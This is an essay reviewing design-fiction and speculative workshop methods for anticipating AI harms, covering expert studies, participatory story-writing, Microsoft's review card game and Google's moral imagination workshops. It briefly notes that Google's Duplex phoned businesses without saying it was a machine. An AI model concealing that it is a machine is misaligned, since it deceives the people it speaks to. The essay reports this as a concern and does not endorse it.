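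A year after the release, the team interviewed twelve experts, some of whom had helped choose the themes at the summit. One design researcher said the film had shown them that they thought too much about one person using one machine. A humanities researcher began to wonder what happens to trust when people treat a machine as something that cares. Both researchers' perspectives had changed, but neither identified a new harm. The interviewers had also asked directly whether the film had changed people's perspective, which encourages people to say yes out of politeness.

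Eight months after the film's premiere, Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that phones businesses to make appointments. Many people objected that it did not say it was a machine. Several experts noticed that the film had anticipated the function, but it is harder to credit it with anticipating the harm. According to Superflux's *Our Friends Electric* (2017), the studio used Karma to explore what a private and trustworthy device might need. The film's safeguards, a personal passphrase and a European data protection mark, mainly protect Karma's owner and do little for the person who answers the phone.

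Designers and audience overlapped even more in a project on AI and journalism. Kiskola, Rydenfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and News Consumption*, collected ideas from fifteen researchers, five of whom formed the design team. The lead author wrote twelve fictions, each a picture with a short text, and the team cut them to six. Eight experts, four of them from the design team, then discussed the fictions in two four-hour workshops, and all eight became co-authors of the paper. The experts found problems with the imagined products, as would be expected, since one of the facilitator's questions was why the products might be "inappropriate or inadequate".

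Because the paper numbers its speakers, readers can partly separate the designers' worries from everyone else's. One fiction, Zenith, is an assistant that tells the news like a cheerful friend and moves quickly from an escalating war to the price of its user's shares. A communication expert from outside the design team asked whether Zenith would know to tell people to close their windows after an accident at a power plant. Another outsider, an economic sociologist, rejected the premise of Discover, an app that adds context to news stories. The sociologist doubted that readers are rational seekers of truth and asked why the app would not give them gossip about politicians instead. A member of the design team, however, raised the worry about NewsLens, which rewrites articles to suit a reader's politics or religion, and imagined it putting a headscarf in every picture for Muslim readers.

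The sociologist's reply shows that people can reject the assumptions built into an artefact. Still, the group's main conclusions were that personalised news would cut people off from a shared reality, weaken their ability to cope with bad news and reduce the diversity of what they see. Critics of social media had been saying much of this for years, and Kiskola and colleagues concede that many of their insights may be familiar. They argue that the fictions show in more detail how such problems would arise. That seems fair for the power plant, but less so for the loss of a shared reality.

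Sometimes the text on an artefact influences how participants respond. For *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures* (2025), researchers individually showed professional designers story cards about a fictional agent called Idy. Some cards included questions with suggested answers. These suggestions help participants who can't think of anything to say, but a participant who picks one didn't come up with it independently. Researchers who use such cards should at least count those answers separately.

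Participants can also write the fiction themselves instead of being shown a finished artefact. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 13 managers and 10 workers did this in six two-hour workshops about "manager clone agents", AI stand-ins trained on a manager's messages and decisions. They first described three to five occasions when a manager's presence or absence had mattered at work, then imagined the same events with a clone. Each spent 15 minutes writing a story, and the others responded to it as if they worked in the workplace it described.

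Their worries were more specific than those in the news project. One manager imagined returning to find himself blamed for things his clone had said. A junior employee said she needed weekly updates and casual chats with her boss to make a good impression and get promoted. Others feared that they would not know whether a message came from the manager or the clone, or that sending a clone to a one-to-one meeting would mean the manager thought their work unimportant. One manager wrote a story in which he could no longer remember what his new staff looked like.

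The researchers had started from the idea that clones would extend managers' authority, but some participants imagined clones being used against managers. In one story, employees questioned an absent manager's clone, found a series of mistakes and got the manager demoted. Another participant imagined working out the goals of a clone called Georgebot and manipulating it to get a bigger budget, which is described in the story as embezzlement.

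Hu and colleagues concluded that workers should be able to keep clones out of some interactions, such as performance reviews, and that managers must stay responsible for what their clones do. The researchers still influenced what participants wrote, because they had chosen the technology and asked everyone to suppose that companies had widely adopted it. Managers and workers also sat in the same room, though the researchers rotated the speaking order and encouraged workers to challenge managers. They report that participants still found it hard to imagine workplaces without the existing hierarchy, and they suggest holding sessions for workers alone.

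The objection is therefore partly right. People seldom leave the topic that the artefact or premise sets, but within it they say things the designers had not thought of. They seem to do this most when they know the setting from their own work. Researchers could test how much the artefact adds by showing the camera-car video to one group of civil servants, giving another group a one-paragraph description of the same service, and comparing the problems each group names.

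### Whether the genre leans towards dystopia

Dunne and Raby complained that design fictions celebrate technology. The design scholar Cameron Tonkinwise made nearly the opposite complaint about Dunne and Raby's own work, writing that everything they and their colleagues make real is "concerning at best and often just horrifying". He wanted more fictions that argue clearly for what would be valuable about a future.

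A gloomy bias can weaken even a method for finding harms, because a designer who only imagines products going wrong will tend to miss the harms of products that work well and that people like. Gloomy fictions also leave out what people would lose by rejecting a product. Zenith began with a story about somebody's neighbour who avoided the news because it made them anxious, and the experts thought such an assistant might reach people like the neighbour.

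In *Experiencing Utopia. A Positive Approach to Design Fiction*, Dörrenbächer, Laschke and colleagues (2020) criticise design fiction for leaving authorship to an elite. They also argue that designers often show an object without the world around it, which gives people vague anxieties. They propose starting from a future that participants would enjoy, and tried this in a workshop with five people. The workshop was about sustainability, but the procedure would also work for AI.

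The participants first completed a sentence about why they felt good in a sustainable society, and gave about twenty reasons. They thought about technology only after that, and one of them invented Hyperpipe, a network of pipes through which households could send each other goods. Next they acted out life with it. A salesperson persuaded the mayor of a small town to buy the system, and a couple used it to send winter clothes to people who had asked for them, then argued about what they were willing to share. Finally, each participant assessed Hyperpipe on camera, still in character. The mayor was pleased that people enjoyed sharing, but had noticed that they now rarely left their houses, and feared that public life in the town would die.

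A designer imagining a dystopia could easily miss this harm, because Hyperpipe causes it by working as intended. Without the final step, the workshop would have produced something close to the "pre-product placements" that Kirby found in films.

The workshop provides thin evidence because Dörrenbächer and colleagues describe only one session, in a short position paper, and did not run a pessimistic version for comparison. Participants also spoke in character, and someone playing a mayor in front of a camera may invent a problem to suit the scene.

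The AI projects suggest that an artefact's mood matters less than Tonkinwise's complaint implies. The camera-car video ends happily, with the city listening and fixing everything, yet the civil servants still named 13 challenges. The clone workshops had no artefact to set a mood, and participants described four useful roles for clones as well as the risks. In the news project, the team deliberately pushed its fictions "to the point of discomfort", and the experts decided that the risks far outweighed the benefits. But their facilitator had asked what was wrong with the products, while Hu and colleagues asked about both opportunities and risks. The interviewer's questions may well tilt answers towards harm more than the artefact does, but it is hard to say because none of these studies varied one while keeping the other fixed.

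### Artefacts that people mistake for fact

Designers usually want their artefacts to be plausible, but a plausible artefact can be mistaken for a real one. Coulton, Lindley and Akmal (2016), in *Design Fiction: Does the Search for Plausibility Lead to Deception?*, concluded that whether a fiction deceives people depends largely on its form and on how familiar the audience is with that form. They also warned that designers may be tempted to deceive people deliberately to reach a larger audience.

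Design fiction can take the form of a research paper. The online magazine How We Get To Next describes a team that wrote a paper about research that had never happened. The paper disclosed this in its conclusion, but it still fooled some people who saw it presented at a conference and some of the editors who reviewed it. The same team designed a phone attachment that would measure a date's heart rate and pupils to tell you whether they were really attracted to you. The team considered making a fake Kickstarter page for it, but decided that this came too close to deliberate deception.

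A more recent example, on AI policy, is *When Policy Writes Products*, a feature on an editorial site of Near Future Laboratory. It reports that speculative prototypes have moved from think tanks to legislators' desks, describes advisory committees that ask for "impact artifacts" in draft rules, and quotes one Thurman Youngblood, who supposedly makes mock catalogues at OpenAI. If this were true, it would be some of the best available evidence that design fiction affects policy.

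The artefact is a piece of fiction written as a magazine feature. Its byline is a string of code containing the date 30 September 2028, and the page lists a reading time for humans and one in microseconds for software agents. According to remarks at the end, some of the institutional reactions are extrapolations and organisation names may be invented. The feature is not evidence that a committee asked for anything or that Youngblood exists.

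A careful reader can work this out, but the feature also refers to real things, such as a graphic novel that NATO commissioned about its own future, and the warning comes after about 1,800 words. Anyone who copied one paragraph into a briefing would pass on a named source at a real company without the warning. Sterling's rule against hoaxes does not fully cover this case, because the feature does include a disclosure. It would be safer to put the disclosure on every part that someone might quote or photograph, including the pictures. That would make the fiction less absorbing, but people who use fiction to inform others about risk should probably accept that.

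### What the number of respondents means

All 17 civil servants interviewed in Amsterdam talked about outside oversight of the city's AI, while six talked about unequal reporting. These counts don't measure how common either problem is, or what share of the city's officials worry about it. Ten of the 17 worked in innovation and research, mostly on pilot projects, and Alfrink and colleagues note that staff in social services might have had other concerns. The researchers also stopped interviewing once further conversations produced little that was new, which is a sensible way to collect a range of ideas but not to estimate how many people hold each one.

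The six who raised unequal reporting showed that the harm is conceivable and that it matters to people who would have to deal with it. They also said that wealthier neighbourhoods already report more rubbish. The city could check how large the gap is by comparing the number of complaints from each district with the amount of rubbish the camera cars find there.

The junior employee's fear about losing time with her boss is harder to check. She knows how people get promoted at her company, but she could only guess whether clones would take over her conversations with her boss, since the stories in her workshop did not describe any clone already in use. An employer that introduces a clone could record how many one-to-one meetings its managers attend in person before and after, and whether the people who lose those meetings still get promoted.

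## Workshops with the public and the question of who does the imagining

Because they knew how the city worked, the civil servants in Amsterdam noticed problems that the film's designers had missed. By the same reasoning, designers will tend to miss harms to people whose lives they know little about. Critics say this is a general fault of speculative design. They argue that most of the designers are comfortable people in rich countries, and that the future dystopias they present are often conditions that poorer or colonised people already live with.

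### The dispute over *Republic of Salivation*

The charge became well known through a quarrel on *Design and Violence*, a website where curators at the Museum of Modern Art in New York (MoMA) published short essays about designs and asked readers to reply. In December 2013 they chose a project by the designers Michael Burton and Michiko Nitta. MoMA's *Republic of Salivation (Michael Burton and Michiko Nitta)* (2013) describes a future famine in which a government matches people's rations to their jobs. Industrial workers get mostly starch so they can work longer on fewer nutrients.

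John Thackara, the design writer who wrote the essay, complained that Burton and Nitta had shown no interest in why food might run out. He thought they should have looked at soil and farming instead of ways to alter the human body. A commenter called Matt made the more damaging point that prices, food stamps and city planning already shape what poor people eat, even in wealthy countries. A designer would have to ignore most people's history to treat this as shocking.

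Someone signing as Anon, who described living in one of Asia's most dangerous cities, said that people outside the rich West would laugh at such projects. The designer James Auger called it "lame" to attack from behind a pseudonym. The next day Ahmed, a designer from Karachi, took up the argument. He wrote that underpaid workers in Asia will probably assemble future household robots, yet the imagined futures leave those workers out.

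The complaint form from the imagined benefits office has the same gap. It mentions claimants, caseworkers and officials, but nothing on it would make a reader think of the people who labelled thousands of payslips to train the assessor.

In *Futuristic Gizmos, Conservative Ideals* (Modes of Criticism, 2015), the design researchers Luiza Prado and Pedro Oliveira broadened the complaint. They point out that governments in many developing countries already hand out rationed meals. They also say that speculative designers' pictures include hardly any people of colour, that the couples are always heterosexual, and that poverty "still happens somewhere else". They do not count the pictures, and a commenter called Linda had already accused Prado of exaggerating, but anyone with a collection of such projects could check these claims.

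Cameron Tonkinwise, whose complaint about horrifying designs came up earlier, also used design fiction to criticize critical designers. In one of the short satires in Modes of Criticism's *Design Fictions About Critical Design*, researchers take an exhibition by Dunne and Raby to Liberia just after the Ebola emergency and leave out the explanatory texts. Liberians, who have recently seen many wealthy white people in protective suits, riot. Their government takes the objects as proof of a foreign plot and expels every foreign company. The satire is a fair warning that an object that provokes thought in a London gallery may look like a threat elsewhere.

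Tim Parsons, one of the project's defenders, replied that it was meant to start a debate and that Thackara's attack proved it had worked. By that standard, any response would count as success. His better argument was that news about hunger abroad has not moved wealthy societies to do enough about it, so it may help to ask people in those societies how they would feel if it happened to them. That could be true, but nobody in the thread offered evidence for it.

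Linda gave the most practical defence. She wrote that a project can't criticise everything at once, so designers keep the setting familiar to make the one strange element stand out. This resembles changing one variable at a time in an experiment. But it works only if the audience finds the setting familiar, and her example was a white middle-class one.

Auger said that most projects run on tiny budgets and that critics were judging a whole field by one example. He conceded that too few projects had brought policymakers, scientists and the public into the discussion afterwards.

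If Matt was right about food, Burton and Nitta missed a point about privilege and also missed evidence, since they could have consulted existing witnesses and records of the harm they imagined.

Lupetti, Van Der Maden and colleagues (2025), in *History-grounded Design Speculation as a Method for AI Impact Anticipation*, make a similar argument about AI. They write that earlier technologies also brought discrimination, job losses and deskilling, but most speculative design about AI looks only at the future. In September 2024 they ran a summer school in Italy for 14 master's students. Before designing anything, the students visited a museum devoted to Cesare Lombroso, a nineteenth-century physician who held that some people are born criminals. Scientists later discredited his theory, and critics now compare some uses of AI to reading character from skulls.

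Lupetti and colleagues concluded that history can deepen people's understanding of the dilemmas around AI, but that designers still lack good methods for using history. The museum visit gave the students better material but did not widen the group doing the imagining. All 14 studied design or architecture, and ten attended the same university in Turin.

### Ten stories by ten people

In participatory foresight, organisers ask people outside the research team to help imagine and judge futures, which answers the critics more directly. For *Hopeful Failure*, for example, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) held two online workshops in which ten Black Americans wrote about a future with AI. The researchers published their script, their prompts and every story, so their work is easy to examine.

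The researchers recruited participants through the lead researcher's own online network, group chats for Black Americans in Seattle and university Slack channels. Of the 172 people who filled in a screening survey, 71 qualified and ten completed the workshops, and each of the ten received a $50 voucher. Participants had to be adult US citizens living in the US who identified as Black American and already knew tools such as ChatGPT or autocorrect. All ten were between 18 and 34, and eight had a bachelor's degree. They had also taken part in an earlier session about AI writing tools, where they discussed cultural exclusion and the loss of African American English.

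Jeffrey Basoah, a Black American researcher and the only member of the team to meet the participants, opened each 90-minute workshop with a tall tale. He said that as an intern in the Amazon forest he had found seven glowing crystals that showed him the future. He asked participants to imagine a world in harmony with AI, where people relied on it as much as they wished, and to think about how people there communicated. In the story, the crystals had passed some of their power into the virtual sticky notes on a shared screen, and participants had to touch the corners of a note with the mouse to receive their vision.

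The writing exercise came from exquisite corpse, a Surrealist drawing game. One player draws a head and hides most of it, the next adds a body, and another adds legs, so nobody controls the whole figure. Basoah's participants wrote instead, and each had eight minutes to introduce a character and a world. They then moved clockwise to someone else's note, read it and wrote the climax. Basoah covered the introductions before everyone moved again, so whoever wrote each ending had seen only the middle. Each of the two workshops produced five stories.

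| Story | What goes wrong | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | A girl loses the watch that plans her day and unlocks her bedroom. | She shouts until someone lets her out, gets used to life without the watch, and orders a new one. |
| Computer-Mind | A woman implants a chip to summarise information and finds the speed overwhelming. | She removes it and works on teaching children the same skills. |
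| Anti-AI | People with AI in their brains become depressed and long for the past. | They rebel, and the government crushes them. |
| Daily-Assistant | A student's assistant cooks the wrong meals and sends nonsense in text messages. | The student turns to a paper calendar and people nearby. |
| Boxing | A fighter's AI miscalculates during his biggest match. | He falls back on skill and preparation. |
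| Translator | A woman's glasses can't interpret a stranger's language and accent. | A great Eye that understands all languages updates the glasses. |
| Cat | A robot cat runs over an elderly person and feels no remorse. | The cat takes driving and emotional assessments and must listen to the victim. |
| Centaur | A centaur reads the narrator's mind and turns out to be the narrator's double. | They rule together. |
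| Helper-Hand | A public help screen guides a vampire to her next victim. | The helper never learns what it did. |
| Mind-Chip | People discover that a secret group controls them through chips in their brains. | They switch off the chips and take power. |

The researchers studied the stories as literature, looking at word choice, structure and historical context. They also coded transcripts of the discussions that followed, working separately before comparing results, and invited participants to comment on the interpretations. Their main finding was a pattern they call hopeful failure, in which the technology in the stories kept failing and this led characters to rediscover their own abilities or turn to people around them.

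The instructions explain much of this pattern. Basoah told the writers of the middle part that the crystal usually reveals a problem at this point, and that he imagined AI had played a significant role in it. He then asked the writers of the endings how the characters had solved the conflict. A group with no particular worries about AI would probably have written about failure and recovery too. And some endings, such as the crushed rebellion and the vampire's unwitting accomplice, are not very hopeful.

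The participants did choose what kind of problem to write about, and those choices are more informative. An AI tool breaks down or can't do its job in only three stories, Daily-Assistant, Boxing and Translator. In several others the tool works much as somebody intended, so a team testing it for malfunctions would have found nothing wrong. The helper gives good directions to a vampire, and the woman with the chip can summarise the Gettysburg Address without thinking about it.

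Basoah and colleagues grouped the worries under dependence on AI, implants without consent, systems whose origins nobody explains, and failures to understand how people speak. Many of these are familiar from films, and one participant said she could hardly think of a film with an entirely positive view of technology. Only one story mentions a character's race.

Participants drew more on their own lives in the discussion. One woman compared the failing glasses with times when people had not understood her dialect. A man suggested that if AI does not support a small language, its speakers may switch to English and their culture may suffer. Another woman was shaken by the story about AI in people's brains, and said that "knowing this country, I wouldn't be shocked" if it came true.

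The earlier session had raised dialect, and Basoah asked directly which parts of the stories matched participants' experience as Black people in America. These answers were therefore prompted, but they could still be right. Researchers had already documented that commercial speech recognition works poorly for some groups, so the first woman named a known harm. The man's worry about small languages is a prediction that linguists could test by following what speakers do.

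The ten stories also influenced one another. Those from the first workshop are about watches, assistants and other practical devices, while most of those from the second have a mythical or magical element. Each person worked on three stories and read other people's notes, so one early idea about a magical creature could spread through the group. Basoah and colleagues welcome this as shared imagining, but it means the ten stories contain less information about harms than ten people writing alone would have given.

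The format was partly a response to Christina Harrington and colleagues' earlier criticism of the usual tools of participatory design. According to Basoah and colleagues, Harrington's team found that using craft supplies and unfamiliar jargon could infantilise participants, especially in Black communities, and ignore their history. Harrington has also run remote speculative design sessions with Tawanna Dillahunt, in which young Black adults imagined future technologies. Such projects cover what participants want, which a list of harms would leave out, as well as what they fear.

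It is hard to say whether the crystals avoided the problem that Harrington's team described. Some adults might find it childish to stroke a virtual sticky note with a mouse. But Basoah's participants, including people who did not think of themselves as creative, said they liked the format. Two said that working without the whole story was difficult but made them think harder.

### Whether different people find different harms

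The ten workshop participants named harms, some of them serious. Because the researchers ran no comparison group, the workshops don't show whether other people would have missed those harms.

Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger used a design better suited to comparisons, a survey that asked 119 people to write scenarios about the harm generative AI might do to the news. The respondents were news consumers, technology developers or content producers, so the researchers could compare what each group expected. Writing in a survey also keeps one person's idea from shaping everyone else's story. But people in these groups differ in their work, and comparing them reveals little about race or poverty, which concerned the critics of *Republic of Salivation*.

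Researchers could test whether benefit claimants see harms that others overlook by giving the complaint form to claimants, people who have never claimed, and AI experts. Each person would complete it alone. Someone who did not know who had written each answer would then sort the answers into harm categories.

The groups would have to be the same size, since more people will name more harms even if they have no special knowledge. If each person has a probability p of thinking of a particular harm, the chance that at least one of n people names it is

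1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

Suppose someone with no experience of benefits has a 4 per cent chance of thinking of a particular harm. The chance that at least one person names it is then 34 per cent in a group of ten and 71 per cent in a group of thirty. If a claimant has a 25 per cent chance, perhaps because it happened to a neighbour, the chance for a group of ten claimants is 94 per cent. An organiser who wants to find this harm should therefore invite ten claimants rather than thirty members of the public. The larger group would do better at finding a harm that claimants have no special reason to know about, such as a security flaw in the software.

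Sorting answers into broad categories could hide some of the difference. An expert and a claimant might both write that people will lose income, but perhaps only the claimant knows that a month without money often means losing a phone, and that the office closes a case when nobody answers its calls. Both answers would count as the same harm, but the office could learn what to change from the claimant's answer. Researchers should therefore record how each person thinks the harm would come about, as well as its category.

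The groups might also name the same harms but disagree about which matter most. In Basoah's first workshop, people worried about dependence on AI but felt fairly safe from it because they remembered how to manage with pen and paper. Teenagers might have named the same harm and ranked it higher. Asking every group to rank the same list would show such differences without depending on how well participants write.

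Even if claimants name and rank the same harms as experts do, inviting them could still matter, because officials may take a known harm more seriously when the people it affects describe it. Researchers could test this separately by giving officials the same list of harms, telling half that it came from claimants and half that it came from consultants, and comparing what they do. If officials respond more when they believe the list came from claimants, participation has changed who is heard, even though it has added no new harms. If they respond more when they believe it came from consultants, claimants will need something stronger than a workshop to be heard.

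It is currently easier to argue that participation changes who is heard than that it identifies new harms. Basoah's participants spoke for themselves about AI, and other people can now read what they said. But the harm most closely tied to their experience, software that misunderstands how they speak, was already in the research literature. One participant linked this harm to the decline of whole languages. That link is less obvious and shows what participants might add, though it rests on a single remark.

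### What participants give and what organisers owe

Taking part has drawbacks. Besides the ten people who wrote stories, 162 gave Basoah and colleagues details such as their race, age and education in the screening survey but did not complete a workshop. Imagining harm can also be unpleasant for people who have experienced something like it. Basoah and colleagues worry that mapping harms can "rehearse stories of danger and violence", which is one reason they asked for hopeful futures. Asking for hopeful futures may have spared people some distress, but it may also have kept some harms from being identified.

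Participants can also feel pressure to disclose personal experiences. In the argument on MoMA's website, Ahmed described the violence in his city after Auger had objected to anonymous critics, and another critic disclosed something personal after a stranger questioned her right to speak about it. Organisers can create the same pressure when they invite people because of who they are. Someone who comes to discuss benefits software may not want to explain how they came to need benefits.

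People may accept these burdens if they expect something to change. In *Cheat Sheet for a Non- (or Less-) Colonialist Speculative Design*, Prado and Oliveira, who work together as A Parede, argue that acknowledging other ways of living is not enough if designers leave alone the power structures that marginalise them. A workshop can easily fail to challenge those structures, because the organisers choose the technology, write the prompts, decide which quotations to publish, and usually have no obligation to do anything afterwards.

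Tonkinwise raised the point with MoMA's curators in January 2014, asking whether they would use the museum's influence to address the issues in the thread or just publish another well-written post. Jamer Hunt, one of the curators, answered that they saw their role as facilitating conversation and that the experiment needed more time. In another of Tonkinwise's satires, hobbyists build drones they saw in a mock catalogue from Near Future Laboratory and cause fatal accidents. A judge convicts the studio because it released the designs "without making any preparations for the consequences" and could not even describe how it had hoped people would respond.

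The real argument had consequences, mostly for designers. MoMA's *Design and Violence One Year Later* (2014) lists the post as one of the two that drew the most dissent. According to an account of the project in MAS Context's *Design and Violence*, the debate contributed to symposia about critical design. The design scholar Ahmed Ansari, who has taught in Karachi, later told an audience at Habib University that Thackara's essay had been instrumental in changing the field. So a few outsiders who commented on the post influenced how designers talk about their work, though there is no sign that the debate affected what people eat.

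Basoah's participants had more control than the commenters, since they could correct the researchers' account of what they had said. But they had no say over any product, because no company that makes one was involved. The researchers hope developers will use the stories to design better technology, but no developer has to read them. *Five Problems with Speculative Design*, a talk by a practitioner who trained at the Royal College of Art, describes the same difficulty in the wider field, where designers had a useful technique but it "was struggling to translate provocation to meaningful change".

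An organiser with some authority could promise more. Before inviting claimants to discuss the complaint form, the benefits office could name the official who will read their list of harms, set a date for answering every item in writing, and agree to publish its reasons for rejecting any of them. Claimants could then hold the office to its promise, and researchers would have a record of which suggestions led to a change. If nobody in the office has the power to alter the supplier's contract, the invitation should say so.

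## Workshops inside technical teams and their effect on products

Claimants can tell the benefits office what worries them, but the engineers who build the assessor largely decide how it behaves. Microsoft and Google have developed speculative exercises for people in that position. Participants may say afterwards that the exercise was useful or that they plan to work differently. These opinions and intentions are not decision effects, because the product may stay the same.

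### Reviews of a product that nobody has released

Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy (2019), in *Judgment Call the Game*, combined design fiction with value sensitive design, an approach that considers human values throughout the design of a technology. In their card game, which Microsoft promotes to product teams, players write customer reviews of something they have not released yet. UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game*, an entry in an online collection of ethics methods, gives five steps:

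1. The team chooses a product, either its own or a fictional one.
2. Players list the direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders.
3. Each player draws a stakeholder card, a rating card and a card with an ethical principle on it, plus a further card that depends on a wild card drawn at the start.
4. Each player uses the cards to write a review of the product.
5. Players share their reviews and discuss them.

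IoF2020, a European smart-farming project, adapted the game and published fuller instructions as *Review Break Game Rules*. The rules cover direct stakeholders, who use the product, indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it, and excluded stakeholders, who can't use it. Three to eight people play for 60 to 90 minutes and write two or three reviews each. They sign each review with the stakeholder's name, and someone shuffles the pile before the group reads it aloud. This makes it safer for a junior engineer to criticise the product, much as Klein's premortem made it acceptable to mention the slow algorithms.

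Suppose the team building the benefits assessor plays a round with the six principles that Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* lists for the game: fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, inclusion, and accountability. Four players might write these reviews.

| Stakeholder | Stars | Principle | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker (direct) | 5 | Transparency | It gives me the reason in plain English, and I clear sixty files before lunch. I used to open the payslips. I don't think I've opened one since March. |
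| Landlord (indirect) | 2 | Reliability and safety | My tenant had never paid late. Now she has sent me a letter about a 28-day review, and my own mortgage is due on Friday. |
| Claimant without internet access (excluded) | 1 | Inclusion | The library gives me half an hour on the computer. The form takes forty minutes and doesn't save. |
| Seller of forged payslips (direct) | 5 | Privacy and security | Very consistent. Once one payslip gets through, the same template works every time. |

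The caseworker's review is the most useful. She gives the assessor five stars because she no longer checks its work. People asked to list harms would probably not start with a satisfied member of staff, but a player who draws five stars has to work out what the caseworker likes. Gloomy fictions tend to miss this kind of harm, and the rating cards are a simple way to look for it. The farming version includes a similar case, in which a hacker awards five stars because the system is easy to exploit.

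The ratings can also keep a review from becoming too simple. In one of IoF2020's examples, a small trader approves of the general idea of a system that tracks wine in transit but can't afford to join. The trader adds that the tracking has revealed more transport problems and that nobody has decided who will deal with them.

None of the players is a caseworker, a landlord or a claimant, so the objection from the previous section fully applies. The engineer who wrote about the library may never have needed to use a library computer. Microsoft Design's *Responsible innovation* accepts that the game should not replace user research. Microsoft offers a separate exercise, Community Jury, in which people affected by a technology question experts and give the product team their views.

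There is little evidence of how the game affects products. Microsoft calls its toolkit an early-stage practice, shared for feedback, and recommends the game for developing empathy. It does not name a product that changed after a game. The World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021), a case study of Microsoft, likewise says the company's tools make empathy easier. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) goes slightly further and describes the game as prompting teams to document ethical decisions. Such documents would be useful because someone could compare them with the product a year later.

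In IoF2020's version, the group wins if it has rich discussions and considers next steps. Passing the reviews to whoever is responsible for the product is optional, so a team could win and still release the assessor unchanged.

### Classroom pitches and practice concepts

Some exercises do not involve a real product that participants could change. In the Black Mirror Writers Room, a teaching exercise that Shamika Klassen and Casey Fiesler described in 2022, computing students take a current technology and pitch an episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong. Students may become better at speculating about harm, and some will later work as engineers.

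Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values*, came closer to professional work. Their toolkit has a library of eight things AI can do, such as detect, forecast and generate. It also has 24 cards about values and harms, 14 for values that a design should enable and 10 for values that it should safeguard. Designers place cards side by side to bring out conflicts between them.

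Thirty designers watched two videos about the toolkit and rated it without using it. On a seven-point scale, they gave it an average of 6.47 for usefulness but only 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. These ratings measure opinion and intention rather than use. The participants were also a friendly audience because they were experienced designers who had worked on AI, as Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues acknowledge.

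The designers' criticisms led to a redesign, but only of the toolkit. Twenty-six of the 30 were reluctant to leave the software they already used for a separate website, and 21 questioned the sliders for scoring each value. One asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6. The researchers removed the sliders, moved the toolkit to the online whiteboard FigJam, and added a blank grid on which designers could plot their ideas against two competing values.

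Twelve designers then had about 45 minutes each to invent an AI product with the cards. The brief was either to support students' well-being or to help city residents feel connected, and designers generally worked outside their own field. One sketched software that suggested a break when it detected stress in a student. The designer then put the autonomy card beside the creativity support card, decided that the feature took away the student's choice, and restructured the idea. Another had planned a personalised news feed for each resident, then wondered whether neighbours who saw different versions of their neighbourhood were really living together. That designer kept the personal feeds and added one that everyone would see.

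These were actual design changes, which are stronger evidence than survey answers, but nobody was going to build the designs. No manager had promised the feature to a customer, and abandoning it meant losing only a few minutes' work. The researchers did not ask other designers to do the task without the toolkit, so 45 quiet minutes and an interested listener might have led to some of the same changes.

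Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues also report that designers who first used the harm cards within the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 substantial revisions, compared with 1.84 for those who first used them later. They conclude that early exposure to harms matters. But designers could use the cards in any order, so those who chose harm cards early may already have been more willing to rethink their ideas, and they had more time left to revise them. The averages are also puzzling, because whole-number counts from groups of eleven or fewer people cannot average 3.26 or 1.84. The researchers presumably weighted or combined the counts. This result is a weak basis for planning a workshop.

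### Google's workshops with engineering teams

The most extensive account of speculative work with product teams comes from Google. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) analyse more than 70 "moral imagination" workshops that reached about 1,000 people between 2019 and 2025. Teams volunteered, and workshops usually lasted one or two days.

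*Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by many of the same people, explains the method. The team first states the values it thinks its work serves. Facilitators then read out a story that takes the team's technology five or ten years into the future and ends on a cliffhanger. Participants argue about the story in character and use a list of harm types to look for harms. Next they practise weighing conflicting values, and finally they write commitments for their own project.

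*Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete example of a workshop scenario. It is set in 2034, when a company in Dublin uses machine learning to steer rain clouds towards a country suffering from drought. Six weeks later, the rain has washed away topsoil there, an area to the south-east is getting much less rain, and farmers in a neighbouring country are losing their honeybees. Participants play the farmers, environmental activists, journalists, the company's engineers and a United Nations spokesperson at a mock public hearing. The journalists may ask the engineers whom they consulted before steering the clouds, a question real engineers rarely have to answer in public.

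Keeling and colleagues argue that a fictional technology lets developers see their own work from a distance, but facilitators interviewed for the 2026 paper said that fitting the story to the team's own project mattered most to a workshop's success. When a story was set too far in the future, participants could not recognise their technology in it. Some senior engineers thought role-play was silly, though one willing participant was usually enough to get the others to join in.

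The commitments a team makes in a workshop are the part most likely to affect its product. Facilitators encouraged teams to add them to documents they already used, such as their goals or the product's requirements. Lange and colleagues found that such commitments kept coming up in later project discussions, while workshops that ended in general conversation typically had little visible effect afterward. This is plausible because an engineer can't do much with a requirement to "treat claimants fairly," but a tester can check before launch that "payments continue until a person has reviewed the appeal."

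This is still weak evidence that the documents made the difference. Teams that cared more about a harm may have been more willing to write it down, and would have kept discussing it anyway. Continued discussion also doesn't show that a team changed its product. Facilitators followed up with teams where they could, but Lange and colleagues say they lack systematic data on whether teams carried out their commitments.

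In one of their anonymous examples, a product team was planning a major change to its technology and found the prepared exercises irrelevant. The facilitators dropped the agenda and asked what was keeping people up at night. The team identified a conflict between fairness and the way its system would scale, and committed to revised objectives for the next development cycle. The account doesn't say whether the product changed as a result.

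In the other example, a corporate restructuring changed a team's project after the workshop, and the team eventually shelved its commitments. The team had also made a presentation and an internal website about the ethical questions. The presentation interested neighbouring teams, and people kept using the website to discuss the questions. Lange and colleagues treat this as a change in culture that outlasted the plan. Perhaps it was, but a sceptic could say that the product plan lost its safeguards and only the discussion materials remained.

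Facilitators invite participants to ask whether they should pursue some of their aims at all, so a workshop could in principle lead a team to cancel something. But none of Google's published accounts describes an AI feature that a team dropped, delayed or redesigned because of a workshop, and there seems to be no well-documented public case at any other frontier AI company. Google's papers also don't identify the teams, so readers can't tell whether any of them were building its most advanced models.

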